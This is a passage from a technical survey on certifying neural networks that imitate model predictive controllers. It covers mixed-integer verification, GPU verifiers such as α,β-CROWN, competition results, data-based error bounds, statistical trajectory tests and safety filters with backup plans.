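| Karg and Lucia's oscillator | 2 | 12 | constraints and stability, up to 6 steps | proved |
| Li and You's double integrator | 2 | 24 | error, using the explicit MPC law | proved |
| DC-DC converter | 2 | 100 | error against a tube MPC | proved |
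| Sosnin and Tsay's plant | 4 | 60 | exact worst-case error | 73 of 100 deep and 25 of 100 wide networks solved |
| Sosnin and Tsay's plant | 4 | 60 | reachable set after 4 steps | all 200 networks solved |
| Masses on damped springs | 4 to 8 | 41 to 73 | error and its Lipschitz constant | MILPs solved in 22 to 3,497 s |
| Li and You's masses | 12 | 576 | error | tested only on sampled states |

Exact mixed-integer certification is realistic for a controller with up to about 100 neurons and a handful of states. A horizon of 20 is manageable for two states but may not be for four. The plant with twelve states involves roughly five times as many neurons and total 0-1 variables as these examples. Because solution time grows exponentially, a faster computer would do little to close that gap.

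Results from different studies are hard to compare because each group used its own plant, solver and time limit. Dubach and Ducard (2022) addressed this problem in *A comparison of verification methods for neural-network controllers using mixed-integer programs*. Detailleur and colleagues list the paper's approach among the methods that certify a network by comparing it with an existing robust controller.

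### Reading a time-out

An interrupted solver reports two numbers. One is the largest error it has found at an actual state. The other is its proven bound, which the true worst-case error cannot exceed. The comparison of these numbers with the error budget determines the result. For a budget of 0.1, the possible results are:

| Largest error found | Proven bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.09 | certified |
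| 0.12 | 0.30 | test failed |
| 0.04 | 0.15 | undecided |

In the first row, the exact worst-case error is unknown, but it is at most 0.09, which is enough for the certificate. Schwan and colleagues also used the bound from an interrupted MILP in one of their calculations. In the second row, the solver has found a state where the error exceeds the budget, which rules out the certificate, although the loop may still be stable. Further computation would only determine how far the worst-case error exceeds the budget, so the engineer can stop the solver and retrain the network.

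People are most likely to misread the third row. If the largest error found has stayed at 0.04 for several hours, the true maximum may well be 0.04, but the solver has not ruled out an error of 0.15. Reporting 0.04 as the worst-case error would make the certificate no better than a test on samples.

An undecided run can still support a weaker claim. In the small plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u, the MPC law is the same for every error budget. A proven bound of 0.15 therefore certifies almost all initial states up to 2(1 − 0.15) = 1.7 in magnitude and guarantees that the state ends up within about 0.3 of the origin. For most plants, a larger budget changes the tube MPC, so it requires a new comparison. Fabiani and Goulart's conditions leave the MPC unchanged, so a proven bound can be used in them directly.

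The other certificates can be read the same way. In a reachability problem, the proven bound must lie within the limit on that side of the set. In the Lyapunov test, the proven upper bound on the change in the optimal cost must be below zero outside a neighbourhood of the origin. If a certificate needs several optimization problems, such as one per face, a time-out on any one leaves the property unproved unless the bound proven by then already meets that problem's condition.

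Some runs end with no useful bound. The relaxation of Sosnin and Tsay's error problem has no finite maximum, so the bound becomes finite only after some branching. An engineer can add a limit that holds by construction. For example, if both controllers keep their control inputs between −5 and 5, those inputs can never differ by more than 10.

There are several ways to continue after an undecided run:

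- Split the set of states into smaller pieces and solve each one separately. Bounds are tighter on a small piece, and the runs can proceed in parallel. But if one piece remains undecided, the engineer cannot simply leave it out of the certified set, because trajectories from other pieces may enter it.
- Choose a smaller candidate set from the start, such as the set of states from which a shorter-horizon MPC has a solution. This again requires a proof that the state cannot leave the set.
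- Train several networks and certify whichever is easiest. The certificate is a proof for the network that passes, so selecting it in this way introduces no statistical bias. With the success rate of Sosnin and Tsay's wide networks, finding one that the solver can finish within an hour would take four attempts on average. The worst-case error of that network could still exceed the budget.

### Certifying again after a change

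Retraining changes the weights, so the engineer has to recompute the neuron bounds and repeat the main optimization. The MPC encoding, the tube design and any invariant set computed from the plant alone stay valid. If only the last layer changes, for instance to remove an offset at the origin, the hidden-layer bounds also stay valid for a one-step problem. In a multi-step problem, the new output changes the states that reach the second copy of the network, so every later bound needs checking.

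Before starting the solver, the engineer can run the new network at all the states where earlier versions failed, which takes a fraction of a second. If the error is still too large at any of them, the solver run is unnecessary. These states can also serve as starting solutions for the next run, giving it a good lower bound on the worst-case error from the start. They don't help lower the proven upper bound, however, and lowering it usually takes most of the solver's time.

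Repeated training can make the total certification time much longer than a single solve. If each certification attempt takes an hour, ten rounds of adding counterexamples to the training data and retraining require ten hours of certification. The full mixed-integer problem is therefore best reserved for networks that have already passed extensive simulation and checks with the faster bounds.

An error-based certificate can still hold after a small change to the plant if part of the error budget is unused. If the small plant follows x⁺ = 1.52x + u instead of x⁺ = 1.5x + u, the difference of 0.02x is at most 0.04 within the state limits and acts like an extra input error. With a budget of 0.1 and a worst-case network error of 0.05, the total error is at most 0.09, so the old certificate holds without a new MILP. In larger plants, a change may act in directions that no input can reproduce. The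 tube must then allow for a separate disturbance, which requires a new design and usually new training data.

When the plant model changes, the engineer can keep the old optimal cost as a candidate Lyapunov function and replace only the plant equation in the MIQP. The encoding of the MPC stays the same because it defines the candidate function and no longer has to match the plant. A reachability certificate needs new MILPs because the plant equation links the copies of the network, but the bounds for the first copy remain valid because the starting set and the network are the same. Retuning the MPC does not affect any certificate as long as the plant and the network do not change, but the network then imitates an outdated controller.

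Large systems with many connected parts allow more reuse. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) describes this for vehicle platoons, drone formations and microgrids, where the certificate consists of local pieces. In the platoon, keeping existing controllers and training only locally reduced verification time from 236 seconds to 61. With 50 vehicles, a method that verifies only selected vehicles took 1,108 seconds on average, while retraining and reverifying everything did not finish within four hours. The networks in that study do not approximate an MPC. A single network that controls the whole plant has no local pieces, so even a small change to an early layer can affect every neuron after it.

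## Verifiers that can replace the mixed-integer solver

A mixed-integer solver solves a linear program for each branch of its search. Neural network verifiers replace these programs with bounds that take less computation. A graphics processor (GPU) can compute these bounds for thousands of branches at once. One such verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines the linear bounds of CROWN and α-CROWN with its own branch-and-bound search.

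### How α,β-CROWN works

The engineer writes the property as an inequality F(x) > 0 that must hold for every x in a box. F can contain the controller, the plant and a Lyapunov function together, as one chain of elementary operations. Li and colleagues describe a run in three stages:

1. Gradient descent from many starting points looks for a state in the box that violates the inequality. If it finds one, the run ends.
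2. The verifier computes a lower bound on F over the whole box. If the bound is positive, the property holds.
3. Otherwise, branch and bound splits the problem until every piece has a positive bound. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown".

Splitting the input interval tightens the bound on g(x) = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5), the function used earlier to illustrate bound tightening. For x between −1 and 1, the maximum of g is 0.5, but α-CROWN proves only g ≤ 0.75, which is too loose to prove, say, g ≤ 0.6. Splitting the interval at 0 lowers the bound to 0.5. On the left half, both neurons are off and g is 0. On the right half, the first neuron is always on, and a linear lower bound of slope 0.5 on the second gives g ≤ 0.5.

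The verifier can also split a neuron into its on and off cases, which a mixed-integer program encodes with a 0-1 variable. If the second neuron is off, then x ≤ 0.5 and g = max(0, x). The upper line (x + 1)/2 still reaches 1 at x = 1, because the calculation covers the whole box. The β in the tool's name is a nonnegative multiplier that includes the restriction x ≤ 0.5 in the bound. Since 0.5 − x is never negative on this branch, adding β(0.5 − x) to the line keeps the bound valid, and β = 0.5 lowers the bound from 1 to 0.75. The other branch also gives 0.75.

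*Clip-and-Verify* improves on this by shrinking the box. With x ≤ 0.5, the box becomes the interval from −1 to 0.5, the upper line ends at 0.5, and the bound is exact. On the other branch, where x ≥ 0.5, g = 1 − x, which is also at most 0.5. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a report from the tool's developers that clipping can reduce the problem size and running time by over 50% when the property concerns a neural Lyapunov function.

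Splitting the box suits plants with few states. Dividing each state's range into 100 parts gives 10,000 boxes for two states but 10²⁴ for twelve. The search divides only where a bound is inconclusive, so it avoids most of these boxes. It can also split the coordinate along which the linear bound varies most, which is the one with the largest product of width and absolute value of its coefficient.

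Unlike a MILP, α,β-CROWN accepts smooth nonlinear functions. It bounds sines, hyperbolic tangents, products and quotients above and below with lines or planes, which fit more closely as the boxes shrink. The sine in a pendulum's dynamics therefore needs no 0-1 variables and no separate allowance for approximation error.

### A Lyapunov condition over a box

A Lyapunov proof normally concerns a sublevel set, but the verifier accepts only boxes. Li and colleagues resolve this by turning the restriction into an alternative. For a box B, a level ρ and a decay rate κ between 0 and 1, the verifier must prove that every x in B satisfies at least one of two conditions:

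- V(x) ≥ ρ.
- V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x⁺ lies in B.

States outside the sublevel set meet the first condition automatically. For states inside it, the second condition ensures that V decreases and the next state is also in the set. If V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, every trajectory that starts in the set converges to the origin.

For the small plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u under the exact MPC law, take V = x², κ = 0.05, B = [−2, 2] and ρ = 3.61, so that the sublevel set is |x| < 1.9. Requiring V to decrease over the whole box would fail, because a state at x = 2 stays there. If V ≥ ρ is accepted as an alternative to the decrease, x = 2 passes because V is 4 there. At x = 1.9 both conditions hold, since V falls from 3.61 to 3.4225 and the limit is 3.4295. The decrease condition holds up to |x| = 1.9036, so the two conditions overlap between 1.9 and 1.9036. The verifier needs this overlap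 because it discards a box only if a single condition holds throughout it. Near the edge of the sublevel set, boxes narrower than 0.0036 are certain to meet this requirement, provided that the computed bounds are tight enough. If ρ were at the exact limit, there would be no overlap and the splitting would never end.

At the origin, the verifier has the same problem as the indefinite MIQP. Its bound shrinks with the box but never reaches zero. For the small plant on a box from 0 to h, the best pair of lines still gives an upper bound of about 0.016h² on V(x⁺) − 0.95V(x).

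The code in the tutorial therefore accepts any value below 10⁻⁶. Boxes at the origin then pass once they are narrower than about 0.0078, but the proof gives only V(x⁺) < 0.95V(x) + 10⁻⁶. This guarantees only that V approaches 0.00002 or less, so |x| ends up within about 0.0045. The eigenvalue test for the linear loop around the origin can cover the remaining interval. The tool can run in 32-bit arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers near 3.61 are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so a few rounding errors could add up to the whole tolerance. 64-bit arithmetic is safer.

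For continuous-time plants, Li and colleagues exclude a small sublevel set V < c₁ from the check and prove that every trajectory from a larger set V ≤ c₂ enters the smaller set in finite time. They say this essentially establishes convergence from the larger set, but the proof does not show that trajectories converge once they are inside the smaller one.

Disturbances are added as variables, bounded by their own box. If a disturbance can raise V by at most ν per step beyond the required decay, the sublevel set stays invariant as long as ν ≤ κρ. For the small plant with the values above, ν can be up to 0.18.

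### Learned Lyapunov functions and training for verification

The optimal cost J* of an MPC suits this scheme poorly because computing it requires solving an optimization problem at every state. The verifier needs an explicit V, such as a quadratic function or a second neural network. The usual way to train such a network is to fit it to sampled states, run the verifier, add the violations to the training data, and repeat. Li and colleagues note that this procedure typically needs a specially chosen starting point and can produce a network that is hard to verify.

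Certified training with branch and bound (CT-BaB) includes the verifier's bound in the training objective. It divides the region into boxes and computes, for each box, a guaranteed lower bound on the margin by which the condition holds. This calculation uses only ordinary matrix operations, so training software can differentiate the bound with respect to the weights. Boxes with a positive bound add nothing to the objective, and each of the others adds the amount by which its bound is below zero. For example, if two boxes have bounds of 0.03 and −0.02, the average penalty is 0.01. If training cannot raise a box's bound above zero, CT-BaB splits the box and continues with the two halves.

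For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, CT-BaB produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. This comparison leaves out training time. CT-BaB also trains the controller and the Lyapunov function together, so the controller can drift from the MPC it was meant to imitate. To prevent this, an engineer could keep the imitation error in the objective, or fix the controller and train only the Lyapunov function.

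### Results from the verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs competing tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a time-out earns nothing. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on thirteen tools, up from seven the year before, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

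| Tool | Main method | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds and branch and bound on a GPU | 1 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | several kinds of bounds, MILP, branch and bound on a GPU | – | 2 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes (symmetric polytopes) and branch and bound | 3 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style logical search with linear programs | 2 | 4 |
| NNV | reachable sets | 5 | 5 |
| CORA | zonotopes on a GPU | 4 | 6 |
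| SuperSimple | linear bounds without splitting | – | 9 |
| nnenum | reachable sets with linear programs on a CPU | 6 | 11 |

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine a search over true-or-false choices with a check of whether the arithmetic is consistent. NeuralSAT records the combinations of neuron states that lead to contradictions so that it doesn't try them again. Its results show that this approach can compete with GPU bounding, and it needs no tuning.

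No entrant relied on a mixed-integer solver alone, so the ranking does not compare these tools with the plain MILPs of the earlier sections. Two of the best tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, include MILP among their methods. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can pass its tight neuron bounds to a mixed-integer program. Verifying a network of up to 100 neurons may therefore still involve a mixed-integer solver, but with better bounds.

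The benchmark closest to controller certification is LSNC-ReLU, which concerns Lyapunov stability. It contains 80 specifications for a single ReLU network with 275 parameters and six inputs, which matches the number of states of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The time limits total 0.6 hours, or about 27 seconds per specification, whereas Sosnin and Tsay allowed each MILP an hour. Eight of the thirteen tools entered this benchmark in 2026, including the five that ranked highest overall. The overall ranking is weak evidence about performance on controllers because it weights all benchmarks equally and many of them test image classifiers.

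For certification, an engineer should also check whether a positive answer from the tool is a proof. SobolBox, which came twelfth in 2026, accepts a property if the range of outputs it finds by sampling and optimization contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges that such answers are not sound. NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a tolerance. In principle, one tool could therefore prove a property and another refute it, with both answers counted as correct. Since 2026, counterexamples must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organizers evaluate the network in a fixed software environment.

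### Comparing the network with the MPC

The worst-case error test is harder to express in these tools. The tutorial by Li and colleagues includes an MPC example in which α,β-CROWN searches for the input that minimizes the control objective from one fixed state. The error test needs the MPC input at every state in a set. Over that set, the optimality conditions define the input implicitly, but α,β-CROWN requires an explicit chain of operations.

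One could add the planned inputs and multipliers to the box as variables. The verifier would then have to prove that at every point either an optimality condition fails or the error is within the budget. For Sosnin and Tsay's plant, with 4 states, 18 planned inputs and 108 multipliers, the box would have 130 dimensions. No optimality condition fails at an actual MPC solution, so the verifier would have to show that the error is within the budget throughout every piece of the box that contains one. It would therefore have to cover the entire MPC law with small pieces.

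An explicit MPC law avoids the problem. The small plant's law needs only a clipping operator, which α,β-CROWN has. The only variable in the comparison between this law and the two-neuron network is x, and the verifier could prove that they never differ by more than 0.34, close to the true maximum of 1/3. A larger explicit law can be written with maximum and minimum operators, if it can be computed.

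GEAR, a GPU solver for nonlinear optimization, comes closer to handling the implicit form. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *GEAR* that a verifier's bounds ignore constraints. For example, if the task is to minimize x on [0, 1] subject to x ≥ 0.5, the lower bound for any box that contains 0 stays at 0, however often the solver splits the domain. GEAR adds a multiple of the constraint to the objective, giving x + λ(0.5 − x). With λ = 1, this equals 0.5 everywhere, which is the correct minimum.

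GEAR does not accept integer variables, but the optimality conditions do not strictly need them. As in Korda and Jones's method, each complementarity condition can remain a product, multiplier × slack = 0. If the multiplier is at most M and the slack at most S, the standard linear bound on the product gives

multiplier/M + slack/S ≤ 1.

This is the same relaxation that the big-M constraints give when the 0-1 variable may be fractional, but the search differs. Fixing a 0-1 variable sets either the multiplier or the slack to zero in one step. Halving the multiplier's range forces the slack to zero only in the upper half. In the lower half, either can still be nonzero, so the solver has to keep splitting.

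GEAR solved 421 of 505 general optimization problems within a limit of 180 seconds, and the commercial solver Gurobi solved 401. A standard verification procedure without GEAR's additions solved none, partly because it did not keep the feasible points it found. GEAR did best on problems with few constraints, solving 322 of the 330 with at most 20 constraints but only 99 of the other 175. It solved none with more than 1,000 variables. The MPC of Sosnin and Tsay's plant alone would add 108 inequalities, 108 products and 18 equations. On problems that both could solve, the fastest conventional solver finished in well under a second, while GEAR took several seconds or more.

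For a linear MPC without a usable explicit law, the mixed-integer encoding is therefore still the more natural choice for the error test. GPU verifiers are better suited to reachability checks and Lyapunov functions with an explicit formula, neither of which involves the MPC's optimality conditions.

### Sum-of-squares and semidefinite methods

The sum-of-squares certificates described earlier cover only small systems. Those from Detailleur and colleagues cover ten neurons and two states, and those from Korda and Jones cover seven states without a neural network.

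The semidefinite program grows quickly with the number of states and neurons. If each is a variable and the certificate uses polynomials of degree four, k variables require a matrix with (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 rows. Two states and ten neurons give 91 rows. Four states and 60 neurons give 2,145 rows and more than 800,000 coefficients to match, far too many for a general-purpose semidefinite solver unless the engineer can exploit sparsity. Polynomials of degree two would reduce the 2,145 rows to 65, but they make the test more conservative.

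### Enumerating the linear regions

Another option is to list the polytopes on which a ReLU network is affine and check each one separately. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) do this in *Hyperlyve* for a Lyapunov function that is itself a ReLU network. Hyperlyve starts from one polytope and crosses each face into the neighbouring polytope until it has found them all, splitting the work across many processor cores.

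V is affine in each region, so its gradient there is constant and its minimum is at a corner. Checking that V is positive therefore requires only its values at the corners. For a continuous-time plant ẋ = f(x), V decreases if the product of its gradient and f(x) is negative. Since the gradient is constant, only f needs linear bounds.

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the two best tools of VNN-COMP 2026, on valid Lyapunov functions with a time limit of one hour. Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor, and the other two ran on a data-centre GPU.

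| System | States | α,β-CROWN (s) | Vibecheck (s) | Hyperlyve (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Two-joint robot arm with neural controller | 4 | timed out | timed out | 143.2 |
| Epidemic model, 5 nodes | 5 | 139.7 | timed out | 3.2 |
| Epidemic models, 7 to 10 nodes | 7–10 | timed out | timed out | 3.2–3.3 |

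The comparison somewhat favours Hyperlyve, because its own training procedure produced the functions. Almost valid functions were especially hard for the other tools. For a late candidate on the robot arm, α,β-CROWN needed 3,160 seconds to find a violation, while Hyperlyve needed 13.

Yarbrough and colleagues also ran two tools that train a Lyapunov function and check it with the SMT solver dReal. Including training, these took 703 and 318 seconds for the pendulum, compared with 11 for Hyperlyve, and both timed out on the robot arm. One of the two tools was the fastest on epidemic models with three and four nodes. All these methods leave out a neighbourhood of the origin, with a radius of 10⁻⁶ for Hyperlyve and about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² for the SMT-based tools.

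Yarbrough and colleagues overstate what Hyperlyve certifies. They report asymptotic stability on the whole region they check, but they do not test whether trajectories stay in it. One of their examples is the system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂ on the square |x₁| ≤ 10, |x₂| ≤ 10. At the corner (10, 10), ẋ₁ = 90, so the trajectory leaves the square immediately. As with the optimal cost, the certificate therefore covers only a sublevel set inside the square.

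The method also does not apply directly to the controllers in the earlier sections. It assumes smooth closed-loop dynamics, and the neural controllers in the tests use hyperbolic tangent activations instead of ReLU. Checking each region separately is also no longer enough in discrete time, because the next state can lie in a different region, where V has a different gradient.

The enumeration has no such restriction. It took 8 seconds on a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, 300 neurons and 39,835 regions, and 16 minutes on a network with eight inputs, 512 neurons and about 6.4 million regions. An engineer could apply the enumeration to a ReLU controller instead of a Lyapunov function. For a linear plant, the next state is then an affine function of the current state in each region. Evaluating that function at the corners of every region therefore proves or refutes one-step containment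 without a mixed-integer solver.

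## Building the guarantee into the design or the running system

Comparing a network exactly with its MPC requires a control law that a solver can encode, which excludes most nonlinear MPC. An engineer can still obtain a guarantee without checking the finished network at every state. One way is to sample the MPC so densely that the errors on the training data bound the error everywhere else. Another is to test the closed loop from random starting states and accept a small probability of failure. A third is to have the controller check its inputs as it runs and replace any that are unsafe.

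### Bounding the error from the training data

Suppose that a network is within ε_D of the MPC at every training state, and that no state in the region is farther than δ from a training state. Over that distance, the MPC's input changes by at most L_MPC·δ and the network's by at most L_NN·δ, where L_MPC and L_NN are their Lipschitz constants. The error at any state is therefore at most

ε_D + (L_MPC + L_NN)δ.

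*Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* turns this into a rule for choosing the data. To keep the error within a budget ε, the training states must cover the region with a radius of

δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN).

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, build a design procedure for nonlinear plants on this rule:

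1. Choose the budget ε and a smaller target ε_D for the training error.
2. Design a robust MPC that tolerates input errors up to ε.
3. Find bounds on both Lipschitz constants and compute δ.
4. Solve the MPC at a set of states that covers the region with radius δ.
5. Train the network, then check its largest training error and its Lipschitz constant.

The final check takes little time because it uses only the training data and the weight matrices. If the network fails, the engineer can retrain it on the same data.

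The main difficulty is the number of MPC solutions needed. With a budget of 0.05, a training error of 0.01 and Lipschitz constants that add up to 4, the covering radius is 0.04/4 = 0.01. Each training state then covers a stretch of 0.02, so the interval from −1 to 1 needs 100 training states. A plant with four state variables needs 100⁴ = 10⁸, if distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. Alsmeier and colleagues use the Euclidean distance in their examples. In four dimensions, this doubles the distance from the centre of a grid cell to its corner, so the grid needs 200 points per axis, or 1.6 × 10⁹ points. At about 20 milliseconds per solution, computing them would take a single processor thread a year.

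The main example is a chemical reactor with four concentrations as states and one feed concentration as the input. The error budget was 0.05, a tenth of the input's range, and the covering radius was 0.0060. Because each concentration varies only between 0.05 and 0.45, and the MPC problem has a solution in only part of that region, 6,417,883 training states were enough. A network with three layers of 32 neurons had a largest training error of 0.0014. In 100 simulated runs, its error never exceeded 0.00086, and no run violated a limit.

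With that training error, the formula gives a bound of 0.041, which is 48 times the largest error in the simulations. Almost all of the bound comes from the spacing between training states. The bound covers the case where the network and the MPC diverge at their maximum rates between those states, which is unlikely for a well-trained network.

Better training can reduce the amount of data needed. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* adds the slope of the MPC law to the training targets and penalizes large weights. The slope comes from differentiating the KKT conditions at each training state. For a pendulum with 350 training states, this lowered both the largest training error and the network's Lipschitz constant. The amount of data needed still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

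### Where the Lipschitz constants come from

The network's Lipschitz constant is easy to bound from above by multiplying the norms of its weight matrices and the maximum slopes of its activations, though the bound is often loose. Alsmeier and colleagues adjusted the weights during training to keep this bound below 3.5.

The MPC law's Lipschitz constant is less certain. For a linear plant, the MILP of Fabiani and Goulart can be adapted to compute it exactly. For the reactor, Alsmeier and colleagues estimated it from finite differences at 10,000 states and got 3.15, but this sample can miss the steepest part of the law. Because the training error was lower than planned, the error stays within the budget as long as the true constant is below 4.59. If the law is steeper than that anywhere, the proof fails. They also numerically estimated the plant's Lipschitz constants and the region where the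 MPC problem has a solution, so the reactor example demonstrates the procedure but is not a complete certificate.

A nonlinear MPC law may not have a Lipschitz constant. If a vehicle drives straight at an obstacle, a small change in position can switch the best plan from steering left to steering right. The theorem in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* excludes such jumps. Alsmeier and colleagues require only that each state have a training state nearby on the same smooth piece of the law. As they acknowledge, dense sampling alone does not ensure this, because a piece can be narrower than the spacing between samples.

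Another difficulty is that the network's output is continuous. If the MPC input jumps from −1 to 1, the network's output at the jump differs from at least one of these values by 1 or more. The error budget must therefore be at least half the largest jump, which makes the method unsuitable for many obstacle-avoidance problems.

Another drawback of this procedure is that its robust MPC plans without corrective feedback, so it must allow for errors that grow over the horizon. In the reactor, this narrows the allowed range of each concentration by about a quarter at the last step where the tightened limits apply. For the small plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u, an input error of 0.05 can grow to 0.1(1.5ⁿ − 1) after n steps. At n = 8 this is 2.46, which exceeds the state limit of 2, so the problem has no solution for horizons of nine or more steps. The feedback in a tube MPC keeps the same deviation within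 0.1.

### Storing solutions instead of training on them

A controller that applies stored MPC inputs directly does not need the Lipschitz constants of the network and the MPC law to keep the state within its limits. In *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees*, Castellano, Pan and Mallada (2025) solve an MPC problem offline with the state limits tightened by a margin. Online, the controller looks for a stored state that is close to the measured one and has a low cost, then applies the input stored with that state.

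Suppose one step under the same input multiplies the distance between two states by at most L_f. If the stored state is within margin/L_f of the measured one, the next state is within the margin of the stored state's successor and so respects the original limits. For the small plant, L_f = 1.5, so a margin of 0.04 allows a distance of 0.04/1.5 ≈ 0.027. If the controller always uses the nearest stored state, 72 evenly spaced states are enough to cover |x| ≤ 1.9.

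The lookup was 100 to 1,000 times faster than solving the MPC problem, and new solutions can be added without retraining. However, storage grows exponentially with the number of states. The performance bound also requires L_f times the discount factor to be below 1, which excludes the small plant unless the objective discounts future costs by more than a third per step.

### Testing random trajectories

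In 2018, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues proposed a statistical test of the error bound. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a refined version in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*. They draw a starting state at random, run the closed loop until it reaches the terminal set, and compare the network with the MPC at every step. The trajectory passes if the error stays within the budget throughout. Each trajectory counts as one test because the states along it are not independent.

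Let μ be the probability that a random start passes, and let μ̂ be the fraction that passed in p tests. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far μ̂ is likely to exceed μ. Let Y be 1 − μ for a pass and −μ for a failure. Its mean is zero and its two values are 1 apart, so a standard lemma gives E[exp(sY)] ≤ exp(s²/8) for every s. The tests are independent, so these expectations multiply, and Markov's inequality gives, for s > 0,

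P(μ̂ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−spt + ps²/8).

The right side is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals exp(−2pt²). Setting this equal to an accepted risk η gives, with confidence 1 − η,

μ ≥ μ̂ − √(ln(1/η)/(2p)).

Suppose every test passes and the engineer wants to show μ ≥ 0.99 with a risk of 10⁻⁵. The formula requires ln(100,000)/(2 · 0.01²), or about 57,600 tests. A direct calculation requires far fewer. If μ were below 0.99, the chance of p passes in a row would be below 0.99ᵖ, which drops under 10⁻⁵ at p = 1,146. Hoeffding's inequality requires more tests because it holds for every possible pass rate.

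Yu and colleagues tested their method on an unstable nonlinear plant with two states and one input. Their stability conditions required an error of at most 0.00026 on an input range of −2 to 2. To come close to this, they used 6 million samples and a network with eight hidden layers and over a million parameters. Of 100,000 random starts, 90.95% passed. The table gives the pass rate they could prove with a risk of 10⁻⁵:

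| Tests | Hoeffding, as used by Hertneck and colleagues | Empirical Bernstein, as used by Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| 10,000 | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| 100,000 | 90.2% | 90.5% |

The empirical Bernstein inequality gives a better bound because it uses the variance of the results. Since each test has only two outcomes, an exact binomial calculation would give a slightly better bound still, about 90.6% for 100,000 tests.

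The choice of what to test matters much more than the choice of inequality. Yu and colleagues also simulated 500,000 random starts under the network, with a linear law taking over near the target, and every trajectory converged without violating a limit. This shows, with the same confidence, that at least 99.9977% of random starts succeed. Testing the error supports a success rate of only 90.5%, because many trajectories exceed the error budget harmlessly. Testing the trajectories directly also requires no MPC solutions.

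Both results hold only if the plant's initial states follow the distribution used in the test and the plant behaves like the simulator. If the real plant often starts near its limits, its failure rate could be much higher. Even with a failure probability of 0.000023, a plant that starts 1,000 times a day could fail about once every 43 days.

Repeating the test can also invalidate the result, because an engineer who keeps drawing new samples until the network passes may eventually certify a bad network by luck. Yu and colleagues therefore require any network that passes to pass a second test on an independent sample. If the engineer retrains and tests ten networks this way, each with a 10⁻⁵ risk of a false certificate, the total risk is at most 10⁻⁴.

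### Projecting each input onto a safe set

A safety filter is software that checks the network's output before it reaches the plant. One type replaces the output with the nearest input that respects the input limits and keeps the next state in a control-invariant set. By definition, such an input exists at every state in the set. The plant therefore stays within its limits even if the network is badly wrong.

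In the small plant, the interval |x| ≤ 2 is control-invariant. If a network returns −0.95 at x = 2, the filter changes it to −1, the only input that keeps the state in the interval. For a linear plant and a set with flat faces, the filter solves a small quadratic program at every step.

Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) note in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* that projection does not establish stability. For example, the law u = −0.5x passes through the filter unchanged, even though it only holds the small plant's state constant. Castellano and colleagues point out that computing a control-invariant set is difficult for nonlinear plants.

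### Keeping a backup plan

A filter can also guarantee convergence if the network outputs a whole plan instead of a single input. Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, build on a filter that Hose, Köhler and colleagues published in 2025. The controller always stores a backup plan that satisfies every constraint. At each step, it does the following:

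1. Simulate the network's plan with the plant model.
2. Choose this plan if it respects all limits, ends in the terminal set and costs no more than the backup. Otherwise, choose the backup.
3. Apply the first input of the chosen plan.
4. Remove that input, append the terminal law's input at the end, and store the result as the next backup.

The shifted-plan argument for MPC works for any feasible plan, optimal or not. The new backup is therefore feasible, and its cost is lower than the old plan's by at least one stage cost. The next plan's cost is no higher than the backup's, so the cost keeps falling. Since the cost cannot be negative, the stage costs must shrink to zero, and the state converges to the target. The proof makes no assumption about the network's accuracy.

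For example, when the small plant with N = 2 is at x = 1.5, the backup inputs are −1 and −1. If the network proposes −0.8 and −1, the predicted states are 1.45 and 1.175. The last state is outside the terminal set |x| ≤ 1, so the controller applies the first backup input, −1.

The guarantee starts only once the controller has a feasible plan. Clement and colleagues suggest that this plan could come from a network output that passes the feasibility check, a known safe trajectory, another controller, or a single MPC solution. In their experiments, an MPC solver provided the plan.

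A disturbance can also make the backup infeasible. For example, with a horizon of 10, the small plant has a feasible plan up to |x| = 1.983. From x = 1.98, an input of −1 should bring the state to 1.97. If a disturbance adds 0.02, the state becomes 1.99, where no feasible plan exists. Clement and colleagues limit their proof to plants that follow the model exactly, so a real plant needs extra margins.

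### How often the backup takes over

The cost test can reject good plans. If the small plant starts with an optimal plan, its backup remains optimal, and the filter rejects every network plan that is even slightly worse. At x = 1.25, for example, the backup has a cost of 6.625, so the filter rejects a plan that starts with −0.99 instead of −1 and has a cost of 6.656.

Clement and colleagues therefore allow the network's plan to cost slightly more than the backup. In their tests, the allowance is 90% of the previous stage cost, up to a fixed maximum. The chosen plan's cost still falls by at least 10% of the stage cost at every step, which is enough for convergence. A constant allowance would not ensure this, because near the target it could exceed the stage cost.

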